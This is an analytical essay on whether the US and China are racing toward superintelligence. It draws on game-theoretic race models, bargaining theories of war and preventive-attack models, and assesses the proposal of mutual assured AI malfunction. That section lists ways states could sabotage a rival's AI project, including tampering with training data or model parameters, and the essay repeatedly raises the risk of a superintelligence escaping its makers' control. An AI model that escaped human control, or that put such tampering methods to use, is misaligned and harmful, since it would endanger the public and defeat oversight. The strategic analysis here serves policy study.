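In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying China could use such chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China on every front.

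Both accounts can be true. The same chips serve hospitals and armies, and the Chinese army buys much of its AI from private companies, so a ban on sales to military customers alone would be easy to evade. An American official who worried only about weapons could therefore favour a ban that hurt the whole Chinese economy. But an official who wanted to keep China poor would favour the same ban, so Beijing cannot infer much about American aims from it. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead was better evidence for the Chinese view, because a country that feared only particular weapons would not need such a lead.

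Later changes to the controls give mixed evidence of American intentions. The United States has loosened them several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. A suspicious official in Beijing might think instead that Washington wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. The loosening could also reflect the influence of companies that want to sell chips, in which case it would be weak evidence of American strategy. Then in November 2026 Washington moved to restrict the renting of chips abroad. An analyst who assumes that every change is part of a single plan will probably see such a plan even if there is none.

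China's response is also ambiguous. By November 2026, its government had still not approved large-scale imports of the H200, although many of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. This is evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, since a government in a hurry to build it would have good reason to use the chips. It is not evidence against a long-term rivalry, in which China might refuse the chips so that its companies would buy from Huawei, whose chips the United States cannot cut off so easily.

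### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they report that Chinese leaders are not obviously talking or acting as though they were in such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating.

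Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described artificial superintelligence as a goal for his company, and the next month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about the subject. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying the best American models. But a company's goal doesn't show that the government has the same one, and a company that copies a rival's model may only want to sell a good product.

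Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public, and China could say and do much the same while running a secret programme. The absence of visible signs is therefore evidence against a race only to the extent that a racing state would struggle to hide them. Such a state would probably concentrate its best chips in one or two projects, leaving fewer for public chatbots. It would also have a reason to stop companies from publishing their strongest models, since rivals can study and use them. Yet Chinese companies continue to publish many of the best open-weight models, and the government's AI Plus targets concern the use of AI across the economy.

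On this evidence, China was probably not making a state-led sprint to superintelligence in late 2026, though it was certainly competing in AI. That judgement could quickly become outdated. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. American officials could then point to Chinese behaviour that their own policy had helped cause.

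### A model of technology races

Whether racing is sensible also depends on what it does to safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state can do the work carefully or cut corners to go faster. The model has these parts:

- Capability, *x*, is what a state brings to the race, such as money and expertise. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and the state cannot change it.
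- Safety effort, *s*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the state chooses. If the state wins, *s* is the probability that the technology works without a disaster.
- Performance is capability minus safety effort, *x* − *s*, so every bit of caution slows the state down.
- Enmity, η, is how much a state minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If η is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
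- Decisiveness, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

If a state's performance is ahead of its rival's by *d*, its probability of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness. For a lead of 0.2 and a decisiveness of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%, which is only slightly better than even. For the same lead and a decisiveness of 10, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%.

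High decisiveness gives states more reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose two states are equally capable and know it. If one lowers its safety effort by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about a quarter of a percentage point when decisiveness is 1, but by 2.5 points when decisiveness is 10. The other state has the same incentive. Given the payoffs above, both will keep cutting until their safety effort falls to 2/(*m*η), or will not cut at all if that number is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions at a decisiveness of 1. Their safety effort is 0.44 at a decisiveness of 5 and 0.22 at 10, which means a 78% chance of disaster at 10. These numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts about AI.

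Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, private information, each state knows only its own. In the third, public information, both states know both capabilities. The first condition is never more dangerous than the second, where a state that knows it is weak will take the risk of cutting safety, while one that knows it is strong can be careful.

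Public information about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little fear of losing. States that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. At low or moderate decisiveness, the first effect is larger, so disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when they are private. In a highly decisive race, the second effect can be larger. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge became safer than public knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6.

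The result changes with decisiveness because close rivals respond to it so strongly. As decisiveness falls, they gain much less by cutting corners, and two states that know they are close quickly become more careful. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and their behaviour changes more slowly as decisiveness falls.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the danger of public information between close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority but sped it up after the Soviet success, and that the first American satellite followed only four months later. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so the cases do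 not test it.

An analyst applying the model to AI has to separate decisiveness from the value of winning. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive lead are making a claim about enmity, because they think losing would be terrible. Decisiveness depends on how reliably a lead in research turns into victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to believe it is high when progress is fast and predictable. The steady gains from larger training runs suggest decisiveness in AI may be fairly high, while surprises such as DeepSeek's R1 suggest a laggard can still catch up. Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI, so we cannot use the model to determine whether the United States and China would be safer if they knew more about each other's AI.

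The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's tests are dangerous too, and both states become less careful because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The extension seems closer to AI, since companies on both sides train and release powerful models during the race.

### An earlier model, in which the leader always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modelled a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up. In their version, the team with the highest score always wins, which is equivalent to infinite decisiveness. They concluded, surprisingly, that teams would be safest if no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

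The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1.5. It shows the probability of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Public information is slightly more dangerous than private information when the teams are bitter enemies, and slightly safer when they are less hostile. But the level of enmity matters much more in this example, and halving it cuts the risk by a third or more in every column. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also find that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

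In both models enmity is fixed and everyone understands it correctly. Real governments have to guess how hostile a rival is. A government that wrongly thinks its rival wants to destroy it will act as though losing were worse than it is, and may cut safety even if it judges the rival's capability perfectly. States in the models may also be uncertain about a rival's capability, but they are never confident and wrong about it, as many Americans were during the Second World War.

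### The German atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists, a strong chemical industry and an early start.

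By 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. The United States did not know this and was just beginning the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July.

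Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about Germany partly explains why the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until after the first nuclear test.

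Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." By his own account, his support for the bomb was a miscalculation. It is less clear that the American government miscalculated, because it kept building after it learned that Germany had failed. By then it had spent most of the money, was still fighting Japan and had begun to think about the Soviet Union. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up. But a state may keep racing even after it corrects the estimate that led it to start.

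The project could also have been a good decision when it began. If letting Hitler have the only atomic bomb would have been 20 times as bad as wasting $2 billion, the spending was worthwhile as long as it had more than about a 5% chance of preventing that. Advocates of racing to superintelligence often reason this way, but the calculation assumes that an unnecessary race would only waste money. If the race itself could cause a disaster, as in the models above, an unnecessary one could be as bad as losing.

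### Arms races and war

In a well-known 1979 study of whether arms races lead to war, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars as a separate dispute, and that this made the connection look much stronger than it was.

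Later results are mixed, according to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1987 Michael Horn found that short bursts of rapid arming did not raise the risk of war. In 1997 Susan Sample found that most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, except those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. The exception for bitter rivals conflicts with *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which finds that the danger is greatest within an existing rivalry. Researchers define rivalries and arms races differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

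These studies are weak evidence about AI. Their findings conflict on rivals with nuclear weapons, such as the United States and China. They also mostly count weapons or military spending. Two countries could race in AI through private companies without any unusual rise in their defence budgets, and that race would not appear in the data. The statistics give some reason to fear that a race would lead to war, but not enough to estimate how likely that is.

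### The case against racing and the case for speed

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and the winner losing control of what it had built. They regard the last as the worst and the least familiar. A race would leave less time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, take money and researchers away from that work, and make it harder for the United States and its rival to share what they learn. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

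Leopold Aschenbrenner had used the same danger as an argument for racing. He argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. The race models offer some support for this, since a state known to be far ahead can take full precautions without losing the race. But in the models the laggard accepts defeat, while a real one might attack, steal the technology or cut its own safety precautions further. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government with a large lead would use it for safety. They say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the right goals, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

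Rendall and colleagues' case depends only partly on China's intentions, which is an important strength. An American AI that escaped control would be a disaster whether China was peaceful or not. However, American restraint would not prevent a Chinese AI from escaping control, and it could give a lead to a government that was racing in secret. Their partial answer is safety research that the United States can do alone and then share. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this research would help even if China were racing, as long as China used it.

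The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter in the 2025 volume that Perry World House produced with RAND, that accelerating the development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. The volume's contributors disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, there is a reason to get through it quickly. While nobody knows what AI can do, each government can imagine that it or its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Working systems would give governments something to test. Rendall and colleagues also cite Kreps among the writers who think that AGI might reduce misperception, because it could be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions.

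Knowing a rival's capabilities accurately would have prevented some past mistakes, including the missile gap. But it would not reveal the rival's intentions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it could make matters worse if it showed two hostile states that they were almost level in a decisive race. Rapid progress can also create uncertainty. If models improve substantially every few months, an estimate of a rival's AI goes out of date before anyone can check it, and governments have less time to work out whether a new data centre is a threat. Faster progress would improve stability only if the period of uncertainty ended in a balance that both sides could see and accept.

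Governments may race even if they accept the arguments against it. A 2025 RAND study models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The study suggests that the incentives will favour acceleration until the two sides can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks and knows that the other knows them. If both governments believed that winning a race could mean losing control of their own AI, racing while the other held back would be much less attractive. The choice would then be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side is willing to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

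In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's military AI, whatever path the technology takes. This policy is useful whether or not China is racing, and it does not require a government to choose between winning the race and slowing it down. But Beijing would still have to judge whether the American preparations were defensive, and Chinese planners might see a system that can counter their military AI as preparation for an attack.

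## When uncertainty makes a preventive attack more likely

A government that fears losing a race can try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. But attacking a major power would do both sides so much harm that the two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined what could prevent them from finding one even when their leaders are rational and would suffer the harm of a war themselves.

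### A bargain that disappears

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, the winner of a war would take it all, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. If both put A's chance of winning at 65%, A expects 55 from a war (65 minus 10) and B expects 25 (35 minus 10). Any settlement that gives A between 55 and 75 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

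Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A expects 70 from a war, so it demands at least 70, while B expects 40 and will concede at most 60. No division of the prize satisfies both, so they may fight even though each is trying to avoid an unnecessary war. If war cost each side 20 instead of 10, A would settle for 60 and B would concede up to 70, so they could reach a deal while still disagreeing about the odds.

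The United States and China might count each other's ships and missiles accurately and still disagree widely about how much AI would add to those forces in a war over Taiwan. But both have nuclear weapons, which make war so destructive that there could still be settlements both sides prefer to fighting, even if their disagreement is large.

Governments can also go to war when they agree about who would win but one misjudges how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 and both put A's chance of winning a war at 50%, but A does not know whether B counts the harm of war as 10 or 30. B will concede 60 in either case, but will concede 80 only if it puts the harm at 30. If A thinks there is a 60% chance of that, demanding 80 gives A 64 on average, because it has a 60% chance of getting 80 and a 40% chance of a war worth 40 to it. That is more than the 60 A could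 get for certain, so a careful government would demand 80 and accept a 40% risk of war.

### Why the two sides cannot compare notes

If state A puts its chance of winning a war at 80% and state B puts A's chance at 50%, both should realise that at least one of them is wrong. They could agree on an estimate and find a deal by sharing everything they knew. However, each would get a better deal by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says. A state may also want to hide its strength, because a rival that knew about a weapon could prepare for it.

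Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan was willing to compromise. But Japan could not convince Russia just by announcing that its army was better than the Russians thought, because a weak Japan might have said the same, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

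A government with a strong military AI could face the same difficulty. If its AI had found a way into a rival's air-defence network, the government could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the rival would then repair.

Governments can make their claims more believable by doing something a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, though mobilisation also brings war closer. Words alone are easy to dismiss. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia did little to change German minds.

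Fearon assumed that states have secrets. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains why states would create them. Suppose two states always settled their disputes peacefully, on terms that reflected how heavily each believed the other was armed. Since neither could see the other's spending, each could save money by secretly arming less and still get the same settlement. A rival that expected this would demand more, and arming would become worthwhile again. Each state therefore keeps its level of arms unpredictable, and some risk of war remains. By this argument, states would keep their military AI secret even if both governments understood that the secrecy was dangerous.

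These models show when war becomes more likely, but they cannot predict a particular war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since states with secrets and reasons to lie usually stay at peace. Gartzke compared explaining why one dispute ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

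### When a rival is growing stronger

Fearon also showed that two governments could fight even if they agreed about each other's strength and aims. Suppose the prize is worth 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war keeps it for both years. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but its AI programme will raise that to 80% next year. War still costs each side 10.

If B attacks now, it expects 150. If it stays at peace, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year, and next year B would have to accept 10, because by then it could expect no more from fighting. Peace is worth at most 110 to B, so it attacks. Both states would be better off with a deal that gave B all 100 this year and 55 next year, since B would get 155 and A would get 45, compared with the 30 A expects from war. But A cannot credibly promise B 55 next year, when it will be strong enough to offer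 only 10.

B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that superintelligence would make this problem especially severe. States normally have some reason to keep their promises because others can punish them for cheating, but a state with a decisive lead could ignore such punishment. According to the essay, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such a lead.

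A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes compensated others to keep the balance. Sharing access to a powerful AI might serve the same purpose, but the state that owned the data centres could later cut off that access.

### Hidden programmes and innocent targets

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that large, sudden shifts in power usually come from a decision, such as the decision to build nuclear weapons. Kocher's summary, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, contrasts such shifts with the gradual growth of the West German and Japanese economies in the 1980s. Neither country used that growth to build a powerful military, and the United States never treated either as a military threat.

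A state that starts a new weapons programme must wait years for the weapons. If a stronger rival can see the programme, it can threaten to attack before they are ready, so the state has no reason to start. Preventive war therefore happens only when the rival cannot see clearly what the state is building. The state may then build weapons in the hope of escaping notice, and the rival may attack even when the state is building nothing.

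A simplified example, which is not the equilibrium in Debs and Monteiro's paper, shows how this can happen. An observer believes there is a 40% chance that its rival has a hidden programme. If the programme exists and nobody stops it, the observer will lose 40 units. An attack would certainly stop it, but the observer would lose 10 units by attacking. Attacking is therefore the better choice if the observer thinks the chance of a programme is above 25%, as it does here.

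The observer looks for evidence before deciding. Its intelligence service never reports a programme that does not exist, but it can miss a real one. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would have programmes and 60 would not.

| | Detects 80% of real programmes | Detects 20% of real programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes found | 32 | 8 |
| Programmes missed | 8 | 32 |
| Innocent rivals | 60 | 60 |
| Belief in a programme after finding nothing | 8 in 68, or 12% | 32 in 92, or 35% |
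| Does an attack pay after finding nothing? | No | Yes |

An observer with good intelligence is reassured when it finds no sign of a programme. If its intelligence is poor, it still believes, after finding nothing, that the chance the rival has a programme is above 25%. An observer that attacked whenever it put the chance above 25% would attack 60 rivals that had no programme, along with the 32 whose programmes it had missed.

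In the paper itself, the rival also decides whether to start a programme, and it knows how likely the observer is to find it. Suppose a programme costs the rival 16 and gains it 40 if nobody stops it. If the observer detects 80% of programmes, the rival can expect to gain at most 8 before costs, so it does not build. If the observer detects only 20%, the expected gain could be as high as 32, which may make building worthwhile. At that lower detection rate, the rival would always build if the observer never attacked without evidence, but would never build if the observer always attacked, which would make the attacks pointless.

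Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. By the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix, the rival starts a programme 29% of the time, and the observer attacks half the time even when it has found nothing. War breaks out in 53% of cases, and two-thirds of the attacks fall on a rival with no programme. With the other inputs unchanged, the risk of war disappears once the observer can detect at least 60% of programmes.

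In a longer version of the model, the observer can make concessions to persuade its rival not to arm. But the more it concedes, the more it could save by attacking instead, so even patient governments can fail to reach a peaceful arrangement.

Kocher took the theory as good news for relations between the United States and China. China already had nuclear weapons, and the only sudden shift he could foresee was a Chinese navy able to operate across the world, which would take decades to build in plain sight. AI fits this picture less well because the United States can see the data centre at Horinger but could easily miss an improvement in training methods that made the same chips far more useful.

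### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq the following month and found no sign of a nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

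Debs and Monteiro treat the war as a mistaken preventive attack that resulted from uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. The simplified example suggests why the inspectors did not prevent it. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials thought a hidden weapons programme could be catastrophic, and many expected the losses from a war to be small. If missing a programme would mean a loss of 200 instead of 40, an attack that means a loss of 10 is worthwhile whenever the attacker thinks the chance of a programme is above 5%. If an inspection that would detect 80% of programmes finds nothing, the attacker still puts that chance at 12%, which is high enough to attack.

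Critics doubt that uncertainty caused the US invasion of Iraq. Kocher quotes the political scientist David Lake, who wrote that everyone in the Bush administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. One of Kocher's readers made the opposite objection, citing a former CIA official's claim that the White House had heard from an Iraqi source that there were none. Kocher replied that the official might have misrepresented what happened, or that the administration might not have trusted the source.

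If Lake is right, better evidence might not have helped, because officials would have explained it away. The invasion certainly rested on a false estimate, but the estimate may not have caused it. Some officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since the 1990s and might have gone to war even if they had known the truth.

Saddam's behaviour also made the mistake easier to make. Iraq repeatedly turned inspectors away and made false statements about its weapons, though it had little to hide. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) gives one possible reason: inspectors would have recorded the location of Iraq's other arms, and its enemies could have used that information. Schram adds that Saddam may have accepted the risk because he expected a limited punishment in 2003, not an invasion. In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed inspections, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities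 for four days and then stopped.

### How close the rival is to finishing

An observer that suspects a programme must also decide when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees its rival's efforts and progress imperfectly and keeps revising its estimate of how long the programme needs. While completion seems far off, the observer gains by waiting, since the programme may fail or the rival may abandon it. For example, if the observer would lose 40 from a finished programme and 10 from attacking, a 5% chance that the programme will be finished within a year makes the expected loss from waiting that year only 2. At a 50% chance, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20, which is more than the loss from attacking.

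An error about timing can lead a state to attack unnecessarily or to miss its chance to attack. In August 1964 American intelligence concluded that China had built a nuclear test site but would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October. American officials had studied ways to attack the Chinese programme, but in September President Johnson's advisers had decided against an unprovoked strike. The case also fits a less noticed result in Debs and Monteiro's model. When the drawbacks of an attack outweigh its benefits, the weaker state can build its weapons even if everyone can see them, and the two sides stay at peace.

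It is much harder to estimate when a rival will build superintelligence than when it will build a nuclear bomb. American analysts in 1964 knew that China needed enriched uranium or plutonium and could look for the plants that made it. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, or whether present methods can produce it. A government that thought each new training run might produce superintelligence would always feel that it was running out of time.

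### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has good reason not to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

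The argument assumes that a rival's superintelligence project is intolerable however it turns out. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. States would therefore act before the project was finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe five steps they could take:

1. **Espionage:** intelligence agencies learn about the project from its staff, devices and internal messages. A single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
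2. **Covert sabotage:** hackers or insiders tamper with the training data or the model's parameters, so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.
3. **Overt cyberattacks:** hackers visibly disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. **Physical attacks:** armed forces strike data centres or their power plants.
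5. **Broader hostilities:** the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already face this threat because data centres are hard to protect. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

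They also propose ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, agree not to fortify their data centres, and build them far from cities. Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid disrupting ordinary commercial AI.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the proposal treats a bid for superintelligence as an investment that rivals can see and stop in time. If rivals can do this, no state should start a bid, but if they cannot, their threats to stop one could lead to attacks on projects that were never dangerous.

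### Objections and replies

Deterrence works only if a state knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly fear the point at which AI fully automates AI research and improves itself without people, but no visible event separates this from the help that AI already gives researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites a critique, *Refining MAIM*, which identifies changes that their proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should settle these matters in advance, as nuclear powers mapped the steps towards a launch. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that two rival states could agree on a threshold that AI researchers cannot agree on.

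Spies and satellites may find a large project without learning whether it is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems inspect code inside a data centre and report only whether the project respects agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. They also regard the unpredictability of training as an advantage for saboteurs, who might escape blame because a failed run could have many causes. But this ambiguity weakens deterrence, because a government that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault will not learn that its rival is enforcing a limit. After a real fault, it may also retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

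Destroying Horinger would not affect the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or copies of a model stored elsewhere. The few thousand chips needed to train one of China's best current models could be almost anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a much larger project that would need an enormous, conspicuous supercomputer. They may be right that the first superintelligence would need one, but they accept that AI development could later need fewer, less centralized computers, and would then rely on inspections.

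Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it has to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone and may be on the territory of a nuclear power. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

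Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks should make physical attacks unnecessary and that remote sites would keep cities out of danger. They also say they are describing how states would behave, not advocating attacks. This last claim is not entirely convincing, because they recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects.

Schram's work suggests that this recommendation could backfire. He calls limited attacks on a rising rival "hassling", and his examples include Stuxnet and Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. Such attacks can prevent a larger war by weakening the rival with fewer losses than a war would bring. But if a state becomes known for being good at limited attacks, its rival may conclude that the worst it faces is sabotage and push ahead with a programme that the fear of war would have deterred. In some versions of his model, better tools for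 limited attack lead to more war. By the same logic, a Chinese government that expected cyberattacks instead of missile strikes might decide that a superintelligence project was worth the risk.

Even a successful attack may only delay the rival and lead it to hide its work. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The delay to an AI project could be shorter, since engineers who had kept a copy of their model could resume training on other machines.

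### Would states really go to war over AI?

RAND has published several studies of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which variables would push states towards a preventive war over AGI. In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that states could be pushed into such a war "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how much AI could change might make leaders more willing to attack, but saying little would leave them unprepared.

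Uncertainty about AGI could make a preventive attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine military university republished, says that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

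In the simplified example, whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose a hidden AI programme would still cause the observer a loss of 40, but an attack on it would work only half the time. If attacking causes the observer a loss of 10, it is now worthwhile only if the observer is more than 50% sure that the programme exists. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the expected loss from attacking to 25, an attack is not worthwhile even if the observer is certain. But if the observer's leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence, and put that loss at 400, the same attack is worthwhile if they are more than 12.5% sure that the programme exists.

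Several analysts think a preventive war is unlikely because leaders would have to accept many doubtful claims at once to order one. They would need to believe that the rival was close to a system that would shift power drastically and permanently, that they had found the right targets, that destroying them would gain more than a short delay, and that they could survive the response. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon doubts that such a system would shift power this way, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive superintelligence.

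History is also somewhat reassuring. Governments have launched preventive attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has started a preventive war against another. However, there are few cases to draw on, and in none of them did a state expect to lose its nuclear deterrent.

Jacob Stokes nevertheless writes in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme actions, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. Data centres have already been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States and was not trying to stop an American AI programme, so the bombing is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's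 AI programme.

A state could also reduce its own temptation to attack by making itself less vulnerable to a rival's AI. This is one advantage of the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. In the original example, if better defences halved the harm from a hidden programme from 40 to 20, the level of belief needed to justify an attack would rise from 25% to 50%.

Covert sabotage is much more likely than an open attack, because the attacker has much less to lose. If an operation would do the attacker 1 unit of harm and has a one in four chance of stopping a programme that would do it 40 units, sabotage is worthwhile once the attacker believes there is more than a 10% chance that the programme would do that harm. A government that would never bomb the data centres in Horinger might disrupt a training run there on such weak evidence. It would be gambling that the Chinese government,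 if it found out, would also see the sabotage as minor.

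## How misjudged AI can escalate a crisis

Even a government that would never start a war over a rival's AI could end up in one if it misjudged AI during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Its leaders might trust their own AI too much, fear the rival's AI can destroy their nuclear forces, believe they have only minutes to decide, or mistake a stray cyber intrusion for the start of an attack.

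### Trusting one's own AI too much

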